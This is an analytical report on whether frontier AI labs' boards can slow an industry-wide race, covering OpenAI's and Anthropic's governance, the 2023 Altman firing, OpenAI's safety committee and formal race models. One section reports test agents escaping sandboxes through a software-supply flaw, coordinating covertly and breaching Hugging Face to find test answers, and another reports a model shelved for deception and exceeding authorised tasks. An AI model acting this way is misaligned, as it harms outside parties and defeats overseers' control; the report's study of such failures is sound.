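# What One AI Company's Board Can Do to Slow an Industry-Wide Race

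## What a board controls, and the argument that it cannot slow a race

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They compete for customers, researchers, computing power and investors' money, and many people who work on AI safety fear that this competition, usually called a race, pushes every lab to build models faster than anyone can make them safe. Like other companies, a lab answers to a board of directors, a small group that has final authority over the company but does not run it day to day. At OpenAI and Anthropic, somebody other than the investors chooses most or all of the directors, in the hope that the board will put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict.

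People disagree about whether a board of that kind can do anything about the race. Sceptics point out that a board governs only one company. If it holds that company back, the others carry on and may overtake it. The sceptics think only a common rule can slow an AI race, meaning a limit that binds every competing lab, by law or by enforceable agreement.

### What directors can decide

A startup's board ordinarily hires and fires senior managers, approves pay and budgets, and advises on long-term decisions such as a sale of the company (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Investors usually ask for board seats in return for their money, so most startup boards answer to investors.

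At a frontier lab, these ordinary powers give directors considerable control over whether and when a model is trained or released. Training a large model is one of the biggest items in the budget, so directors can block it by refusing to fund the computing power. A board that approves the lab's safety policy sets the tests a model must pass before training continues or customers get access. It can also order a delay in a particular case. If directors cannot get their way, they can replace the chief executive. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, though he returned within a week.

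OpenAI's board-level powers over safety are unusually explicit. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitments that Delaware's attorney general secured before agreeing not to object to the company's October 2025 reorganisation. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors, can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

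But the commitment mentions only release, not training. The committee also oversees development, and a broad reading of its power to require "mitigation measures" might cover pausing a training run. Outsiders cannot easily check this. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the reorganisation, notes that the committee's earlier powers apparently rest on a non-public document from September 2024. The omission of training matters because an unreleased model can still do harm. Thieves can copy it from the lab's servers, and staff can use it inside the company.

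A July 2026 commentary, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, argues that even a board that can fire the chief executive cannot say "not yet" to the next training run unless it answers to something other than the share price. This understates the board's power, since any board can decline to fund a run. It is plausible, though, that a board answering to the share price would lack the motive. Directors elected by investors have little reason to hold back the company's main product, so a good deal depends on who elects them.

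### Who picks the directors

A public-interest director is a board member chosen or assigned to protect the public or a stated mission, not only investors. Among frontier labs, OpenAI uses a foundation to find such directors, and Anthropic uses a trust.

OpenAI's operating company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This power comes from special voting rights, since the Foundation held 26% of the shares after the reorganisation, slightly less than Microsoft. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider the mission alone.

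The weak point is that the two boards have nearly the same members. At the reorganisation, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also took a seat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain objects that the right to dismiss the company's directors means little if the people who hold it are loyal mainly to the company. It adds that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. It also raises a concern about a warrant that gives the Foundation extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, because the warrant rewards speed.

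Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, elect some of its directors, and stockholders elect the rest. Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan in April 2026 gave the trust's choices a majority of the board. The trust's weakness is that investors could end it. When Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has neither a foundation nor a trust of this sort, and its shareholders elect the whole board.

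No government appoints a director at OpenAI or Anthropic. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, July 2026) describes reported talks about public ownership of part of OpenAI. *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Anthropic had held no such talks with the White House. A 5% stake would not by itself bring a board seat.

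The nearest American example is Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation added to its board and its safety committee in September 2026. Christiano is a prominent researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that evaluates frontier models. But he does not represent the government on the board. The Foundation, not the government, chose him, and in his government job he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

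China has state-appointed directors at subsidiaries of companies that also train large AI models. In April 2021 the main domestic subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sold a 1% stake to a state-owned firm. The deal let the government appoint a director, Euronews (2021) reported, and South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat* identified the new director as Wu Shugang, a government official. Sayari (2026) describes a similar deal in January 2023, when a fund belonging to China's internet regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. A new director there has the same name as one of the regulator's mid-level officials. The regulator used that stake to tighten control over content on a video site and a web browser, which is different from guarding against dangerous AI. At the AI company DeepSeek, China's national AI fund is the only outside investor exempt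 from terms that deny the others a vote, according to a Reuters story in Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, though having a vote does not mean having a board seat.

### Harm from one lab, harm from any lab

What a director can achieve depends on the kind of risk, regardless of how the director was chosen. Own-lab risk is the chance that one lab's own models cause serious harm. Industry risk is the chance that any lab's models cause serious harm, and it depends on what all the labs do.

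Labs now run their models as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. An agent might escape its test environment and break into another organisation's systems. The lab controls everything that could prevent this: whether the agent has internet access, who watches it, and whether staff stop the tests at the first warning sign. Its board can give orders on all of these without any rival's agreement. A board can also act alone to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the lab's safeguards. The board can pay for better security, restrict which employees can reach the weights, or refuse to train a model that the lab cannot yet protect.

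The date on which somebody first builds a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon depends on which lab gets there first. If the leading lab is three months ahead of the next one and its board pauses for a year, that date is delayed by three months at most. If the lab in third place pauses, the date doesn't change. A longer delay would require holding back every lab close to the front, which no single board can do.

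The two risks overlap. A lab's models contribute to industry risk, so a board that makes them safer lowers that risk by some amount. A lab's failure to prevent the theft of a model can also raise industry risk, because the thief becomes another developer with a powerful model.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on boards usually comes in fragments. Assembled, it has four premises:

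1. A board's authority ends at its own company.
2. The worst risks depend on what the whole industry does.
3. Rivals will not slow down because one lab does.
4. A lab that falls behind loses its influence on safety.

The argument is against unilateral restraint, which means one lab slowing, pausing or withholding a model without any promise that its rivals will do the same. People who make the argument tend to conflate two conclusions that need different support: that such restraint achieves little, and that it makes things worse.

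Suppose one lab's models have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, all the other labs' models together have a 10% chance, and the two risks are independent. The industry-wide risk is then 1 − (0.96 × 0.90), or 13.6%. If the lab's board becomes more cautious and cuts the lab's own risk to 1% while rivals carry on as before, the industry-wide risk falls to 10.9%. Most of the risk remains because it came from the other labs. As long as rivals don't change their behavior, one lab's restraint may do little to reduce the total risk, but it cannot increase it, whatever numbers we choose.

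For restraint to backfire, the risk from the other labs has to rise because the careful lab stepped back. This is the work that the premise about lost influence does. A lab at the frontier can show that a safety method works on the strongest models, attract the researchers who want to study them, and get a hearing when governments write rules. If it drops back, less careful companies may set the habits of the industry. In the example, the others' risk would have to climb from 10% to about 12.7% before the board's caution had achieved nothing, and beyond that point the caution would have done damage. (Rivals might also speed up, because customers and staff come over to them. That would be harmful too, but it is a stronger claim than the one in the list, which is only that they will not slow.)

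The premise about influence assumes that the lab was more careful than whoever takes its place, a condition that people who use the premise often leave out. If the lab was no better than its rivals, the public loses nothing when it falls behind. The length of the delay also matters, because a lab that ships a model three weeks late has probably not lost standing with anyone.

Hardly anyone disputes that a board's legal authority stops at its own company. Companies can make promises to one another, though, and the White House accord of September 2026 and the proposals to pace all frontier labs are the places to look for how far such promises go. OpenAI made an older promise in its Charter, a statement of principles, which commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before it does. The attorneys general made the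 operating company adopt the Charter, but Not For Private Gain points out that this promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would need to be to bind the company legally.

Whether the premise about industry risk holds depends partly on how close the labs are to one another. A company with a two-year lead would largely determine when a dangerous capability arrived, so its board would matter a great deal. Incident records are also relevant because they show how much actual harm starts with failures inside one lab. Rivals' reactions can be studied through formal models of races, which work out when a competitor's best response to restraint is to slow down, carry on or speed up. There is also historical evidence, because Anthropic for a time had a public pledge to pause alone, and its competitors' behaviour during that period is on record.

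Influence is the hardest of the four to observe. The usual example is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman. A November 2023 commentary from IMD, a Swiss business school, argued that the board had apparently wanted to slow AI development but would probably achieve the opposite, and that people with serious safety concerns would now struggle to get a hearing in Silicon Valley. This is an early version of the lost-influence premise, but it was a forecast made in the immediate aftermath of a bungled firing. Even if directors lose standing by mishandling a dismissal, that doesn't show that a lab would lose standing by releasing a model late.

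### The debate after 2023

Roberto Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), the best-known statement of the sceptical view, drew lessons from the same episode for companies that develop dangerous technology. As Board Agenda summarised them, a company that is serious about a social purpose has to constrain both its investors and its executives. Even then, it will struggle against what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", its slide toward profit. Independent directors are not enough either, because they still need some reason to pursue the social goal. Tallarita's best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable. He also wanted directors who see AI's risks differently from the people who build it.

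Matteo Gatti, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell, explains how the drift works. Investors in OpenAI had no formal say over the board, but Microsoft could offer to hire Altman and his team, acquiring much of what made the company valuable without buying it. Any tightly constrained lab has this problem as long as its staff can take their knowledge to a company without constraints. The *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* survey in the Harvard Law Review adds that AI startups depend unusually heavily on scarce talent and on the resources of big technology companies, so a board also faces pressure from those without shareholder votes. Tallarita also expected a company that truly ruled out profit to raise less capital than one that kept the matter vague.

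Events have only partly supported the prediction that investors would flee. OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $150 billion in the autumn of 2024. A year later the Foundation's 26% stake was worth roughly $130 billion, which puts the whole company near $500 billion, with a nonprofit still in control. Investors evidently stayed, but the reorganisation that gave the Foundation this stake also removed the caps on their returns. Investment continued while the constraints loosened, which is close to what one would expect from Tallarita's account of drift.

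Tallarita's gravest warning was that a board may lose control of its company's AI. No contract can foresee everything, so companies give the board the final right to decide what to do when something unforeseen happens. That right is useful only if the board's decisions can be carried out, and directors who vote to switch off an uncontrollable AI system may be unable to do so. Tallarita therefore called for extraordinary legal controls, like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. He concluded that corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", but allowed that it could help in a transitional phase.

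Tallarita's argument differs from the one about the race, because the board he describes would fail even if its company had no competitors. Money would sway it, or it would act too late. If he is right about drift, boards are unreliable even at limiting risks from their own lab, where their legal powers are greatest. The point about uncontrollable systems is narrower, and gives directors a reason to use their powers before a training run or a release, while those powers still work.

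McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, were more hopeful about boards, partly because they had less faith in governments. In their view, regulators know less than the companies they regulate, companies can capture them or move abroad, and a government in a military AI race might become the most dangerous actor. They also did not trust the public benefit corporation by itself, since a company can treat the public purpose as a pretext. They liked that people other than shareholders controlled the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, or soon would. They found some encouragement in Denmark, where foundations often own businesses. Most studies find that such companies do about as well financially as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. This evidence helps answer whether a foundation can run a business responsibly,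 but it is less useful for predicting what happens when a company might lose its place in the market by delaying a few months.

They conceded nearly all of the sceptics' argument about competition. Caution at OpenAI or Anthropic "does no good", they wrote, if rivals race ahead, and profit-seeking rivals may find it easier to raise capital and hire away engineers. "No good" is about right as a description of what one board can do about other companies' models. It is too strong if taken literally, because a board could have prevented a disaster that its own lab would have caused, as the arithmetic above shows.

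Their remedy was to use public policy to favor labs with stronger governance. These labs could get lighter regulation, preference in government contracts or access to shared intellectual property. Regulators could also insist on appointing one or a few directors, never a majority, to gain information and a voice on the board. In the extreme version, the law would allow only companies with an approved structure to develop AI. This common rule would remove the less constrained competitor, at least within the country that passed it. Fan and Nguyen, working from corporate law, similarly proposed requiring a board-level AI safety committee at every AI startup. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, was closer to Tallarita. He stressed that external regulation remains important and warned against letting corporations undermine it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein had a related fear that their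 own idea might reassure regulators into doing less than they should.

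## OpenAI's board in 2023 and its safety committee since

A board should at least be able to restrain the company it governs, whether or not it can slow the industry. OpenAI has tested this more publicly than any other lab. In November 2023 its directors dismissed the chief executive, about the most drastic step a board can take, and reversed the decision within five days. Since 2024 a committee of directors has held narrower powers over safety and has used them mostly in private. In 2026 OpenAI twice held back models on safety grounds, though it is far from clear that directors had much to do with it.

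### Five days in November

On the morning of Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members. Sam Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman chaired the board and Ilya Sutskever was the company's chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. The directors chose their own successors and had full control of the operating company, so its investors could not vote them out. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reconstructs what happened next, largely from press reports.

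At noon the directors other than Brockman told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. They said publicly that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman left the same day. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the operating company and had committed up to $13 billion to it, got a few minutes' notice.

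Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI and to Murati, but it privately pressed the board to bring Altman back. Other investors, led by Thrive Capital, did the same, and OpenAI's senior managers also negotiated for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission. This was a defensible reading of OpenAI's own documents, which had warned every investor that they might lose all their money and would be wise to think of their investment as something like a donation.

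On Sunday, November 19, the board refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the livestreaming site Twitch. The four remaining directors told staff that removing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier and now publicly regretted it. On Wednesday, November 22, the board gave in. Altman came back as chief executive, and the company announced that every director except D'Angelo would step down. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings but later gave it up. Altman regained a board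 seat the following March.

### Was it about safety?

People still disagree about why the directors removed Altman. Their statement complained about his lack of candour and did not mention safety or the pace of development. Fried and Reiter think the directors were apparently motivated in part by worry that he was bringing products to market too hastily, but they allow that the directors may simply have disliked him. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper of hers that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Fortune (2025) reported that two insiders, Murati and Sutskever, had also questioned whether Altman was right for the job.

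Candour and safety are hard to separate here. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner also said the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. If so, they had no chance to delay its release.

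Even if the directors acted only because they felt misled, their complaint bore on their ability to oversee releases. But nobody has established that they meant the firing to slow the AI race. Commentators who treat it as such an attempt, and then conclude that slowing down is futile, are assuming that motive.

### How competition limited the board from inside

How the board lost is better documented than why it acted, and it matters whatever the reasons were. The directors kept their legal powers. No court overruled them, and the investors had no vote. But nearly all the employees could leave at once for Microsoft, a partner that had the money to hire them and, by the end of that weekend, was offering to become a competitor. If all 700 had gone, the directors would have governed a company with about 70 employees, while the others built much the same models at Microsoft with no nonprofit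 in charge.

An outside offer determined whether OpenAI's board could act at all, whereas the usual argument about races concerns what rivals do after a lab slows down. Directors who believed that Altman was unsafe had to compare him running OpenAI under their supervision with him running most of the same team elsewhere, unsupervised. The second was probably worse by their own view of the mission.

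Financial pressure and staff pressure reinforced each other, because employees owned part of the operating company and many would have lost a lot of money if it collapsed. Money alone doesn't fairly explain the letter, since by Hagey's account the board never persuaded executives and employees that Altman should go. Staff also care about the work itself, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that even engineers who worry about AI risk want to work on the most advanced systems. If so, a lab that slows down may lose some of the people who agree with its reasons for doing so.

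Staff cannot block everything a board wants. The November revolt needed a popular leader, a wealthy company ready to hire within two days, and a demand simple enough to fit in a letter. A postponed release offers none of these, and few people resign because a model comes out in March instead of January. The threat of mass resignation should be most serious when directors remove a chief executive, or order a pause so long that employees think the lab has given up its place at the frontier. It would also be weaker if every lab were bound by the same rule, because staff who left to escape the restrictions would face them again at the next lab.

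### Fried and Reiter on directors who do too much

Tallarita and other critics expect public-interest boards to do too little, while Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, worry that they will do too much. Fried and Reiter call directors like OpenAI's "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who answer to nobody. Their mistakes can be large because investors can't remove them and a mission like benefiting humanity is too open-ended for any pay scheme to reward them for pursuing it well.

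The only earlier example Fried and Reiter could find is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies set up a board controlled by independent directors, who chose their own successors and had authority over the brand's social mission. For two decades the directors settled their disputes with Unilever in private. Then in July 2021 they announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. In 2022 Unilever enabled the Israeli licensee to sell the ice cream there permanently. The directors had hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted, a combination that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

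Fried and Reiter see the same combination at OpenAI. Firing Altman nearly wiped out the investors' stakes. He returned, while most of the directors who had tried to check him left. Murati and Sutskever, whom press reports described as among the more safety-minded people at the company, eventually left too, and both started competing ventures. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe. If they are right, the board's action also increased the number of companies in the race.

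Fried and Reiter's paper has obvious limits, some of which they acknowledge. It rests on two cases, one of them about an ice cream business, and they do not claim that guardians always fail. Fried also discloses having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. OpenAI's investors did not lose their money, and by March 2026 the company had raised funds at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The near miss still matters, particularly to the people who nearly lost everything. But a board that must put a mission first will sometimes cost investors money, and Fried and Reiter accept that such losses alone would not show that the arrangement had failed.

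Fried and Reiter's case therefore depends on the claim that the directors damaged their own mission, and the evidence for that is thinner. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had never acted, or whether Murati and Sutskever would have stayed. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors chosen by investors would have caused either crisis. They are probably right, but such directors would also have had much less reason to intervene over safety, which is an advantage only if intervening was wrong.

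Danish companies whose foundation boards choose their own successors do well, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein found encouraging. But Fried and Reiter make a good point that at a company like the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the foundation's mission and the investors' interests align, so they rarely conflict. At an AI lab, they may conflict over any large training run.

Fried and Reiter agree with the sceptics about competition. They expect unguarded companies to rush to take any profitable opportunities that guarded ones give up.

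### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after the crisis. Altman was on the committee at first but stepped down later that year. According to OpenAI (2025), a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, while the committee oversees major releases and can delay them.

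The Decoder reported that OpenAI's safety committee had four members in September 2024: Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Adam D'Angelo. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. D'Angelo is the only one of the four directors who removed Sam Altman to have served on the committee. He runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer.

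The committee's current powers come from OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with Delaware and California. The Delaware commitment lets the committee halt a release but leaves open whether it can stop a training run. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee a stronger claim to that power, because it requires the company to sign a contract granting the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, in development as well as deployment. With an approval right, the company has to come to the committee first, whereas a power to halt is useful only if directors notice a problem and step in.

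How much this adds depends on what counts as an action relating to safety and security. OpenAI must show the contract to California's attorney general but has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company needs the committee's agreement before starting a large training run. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose the wording.

The other conditions concern information, independence and resources. Kolter may not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all board and committee meetings. The company must give him everything its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they get about safety. This should prevent a repeat of the ChatGPT episode if the directors themselves are informed, but the agreement does not guarantee that Kolter will hear of anything executives keep from the board.

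Both states also wanted more separation between the boards of the Foundation and the company. The Delaware Department of Justice required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find only one such director, Kolter. David Vélez and Robin Vince had joined both boards in July, and each runs a company that buys OpenAI's products. By the group's count, six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Christiano's appointment in September would meet Delaware's requirement if Christiano stays off the company's board.

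The California agreement obliges the company to lend the Foundation staff and technology free of charge, and lets the Foundation's board decide what is reasonable if they disagree. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had anyone working full time on overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation, which is odd because its committee has the last word on safety.

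Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that it could request delays until the company had dealt with particular risks, but would not say whether it had ever done so. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He also said that on many other occasions its requests for more information before a final review had delayed a model, and that nobody had pushed back.

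This testimony, given nine days after the date on Fried and Reiter's paper, is the best evidence that directors can restrain a frontier lab without destroying it. The committee's members are as independent of investors as the 2023 board was, and they got their delays without a revolt. But in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter did not say which models were delayed, when, or for how long. The absence of pushback may mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays they could easily tolerate.

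The agreements also give the committee leverage that would have helped the 2023 directors. If executives resisted a decision to block a release, the committee could point to written commitments to two attorneys general, who might intervene. The attorneys general could not stop employees from leaving, though.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages to the sandboxes, then searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test. According to Not For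 Private Gain, about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests without realising what the message board meant. The people in charge of the repair did not know what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

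This is a very pure case of own-lab risk. It is less clear whether directors could have helped. Not For Private Gain does not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. One team's warning had not reached the managers handling the July outage, so it may well not have reached part-time directors either.

The committee's best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Only oversight of development could have applied to it. The approval right in the California agreement might have been enough if OpenAI had regarded a risky internal test as something that needed approval.

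### Who ordered the pause

After the breach, OpenAI stopped or slowed several parts of its work. On August 7, it also announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the breach. Critical is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

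The dates below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), both public updates on the pause. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

| What OpenAI held back | How long |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From just after the breach; OpenAI restarted them case by case |
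| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for customers | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Astra's development and release | Parts of both, for several weeks; release came in early September |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on September 1 |

The hold on the largest run lasted a little under six weeks, if it began when OpenAI discovered its part in the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and product work continued during the hold.

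The public record suggests that executives made these decisions. OpenAI's August account of the pause does not mention the board or the committee. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke to reporters about the changes, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A second-hand report, iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026), attributes the decision to OpenAI's leadership.

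In its first account of the breach, OpenAI (2026) said that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls and their effect on research. In another update, OpenAI (2026) promised an investigation with the committee's oversight. These briefings are a clear improvement on the earlier board's position, which was to learn about ChatGPT on Twitter, but being informed isn't the same as ordering a pause. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so the directors may have pressed for a pause in private, though no published document shows that they did.

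OpenAI delayed Astra partly because its Preparedness Framework, written in advance, required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explained. Directors who cannot follow every test can still exert influence through such a policy by insisting on clear thresholds and checking that executives respect them. But this policy was incomplete. OpenAI had meant to specify the safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising them for Astra.

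The company's new emergency procedure also suggests where directors can be useful. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects on-call staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. No board could meet that quickly, but it could make sure that such a rule exists, that on-call staff have the authority to follow it, and that nobody restarts a run without good reason. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who may stop and restart runs, but has not said publicly what part directors will play.

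### What the pause cost

OpenAI reported significant cost and delay to its most advanced research but gave no dollar figure. It moved staff to security and alignment work. Its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored.

The pause came at a bad time for OpenAI. Anthropic had recently overtaken it in annualised revenue and was ahead in AI coding, and several senior executives had just left OpenAI, as ThePrint noted. OpenAI was also preparing to go public. But press accounts attribute Anthropic's lead mainly to Claude Code, its coding product, and there is no good reason to blame the pause for it.

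OpenAI also remained among the leading labs. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Within days OpenAI revealed that an even more powerful model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. A lab can evidently stop some of its most important training for several weeks without falling behind.

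A pause of six months or a year might end differently, but OpenAI's leaders seem reluctant to try one alone. In September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and by November the company was proposing shared limits for all the leading labs.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's other act of restraint in 2026 was closer to the committee's purpose. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

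The public explanation again came from an executive. It is unclear whether the committee asked for the delay, approved it or only heard about it. Even if the committee did nothing, its existence may have affected the decision, because executives who expect directors to refuse a release have less reason to propose one. Outsiders would see little evidence of that influence, so they should be cautious about either crediting the committee with the decision or dismissing its role.

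OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which suggests that customers waited weeks rather than months for an upgrade. Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models on October 12, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI therefore gave up the chance to have a new model on sale when Meta's arrived, though how many customers it lost as a result is unknown. Neither release shows that a rival sped up because OpenAI had held back. Labs prepare models like these for months, so Meta and Anthropic had almost certainly begun work on theirs before they heard about GPT-6.1.

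## A calculation: one of three racing labs slows down

OpenAI's rivals did not visibly speed up when it held back models in 2026. But a delay of weeks is a weak test, and nobody can observe what the rivals would have done without it. Economists can instead use a mathematical model to slow one lab down and calculate how the others respond. Gan (2026) did this for three equal labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57% when one lab almost stops its research, and to 6% when a common rule makes all three do the same.

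These percentages rest on assumptions that nobody can check yet, and the model omits some things a director would care about. The calculation is still useful because it shows why slowing one lab achieves so much less than slowing all three.

### An earlier race model

This line of work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity toward one another, e, ranges from 0, if they don't mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

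Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. With n teams, each would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = μ/(en). With three teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team takes a third of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is two thirds. With two teams it is one half. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more teams and more enmity usually raise the risk and, more surprisingly, that better information about the teams' capabilities usually does too.

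In this setting, one team's caution hardly changes the chance of disaster. If one of the three teams took full precautions while the others stayed at a third of that level, the formulas imply that the cautious team would win about one race in 81, and only the winner's AI is assumed to be able to do harm. Real labs can cause harm without winning, as the Hugging Face breach showed. In the newer model, every lab adds to the danger wherever it finishes, so a single board can do more to reduce it.

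### The labs, the danger and the prize

Gan's model covers what AI forecasters call a takeoff period, which starts when AI can fully automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among safety research, serving customers, and capability research, which produces stronger models. The lab chooses the share x that goes to capability research and keeps it fixed for the whole period. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Labs that race put 50% into capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months.

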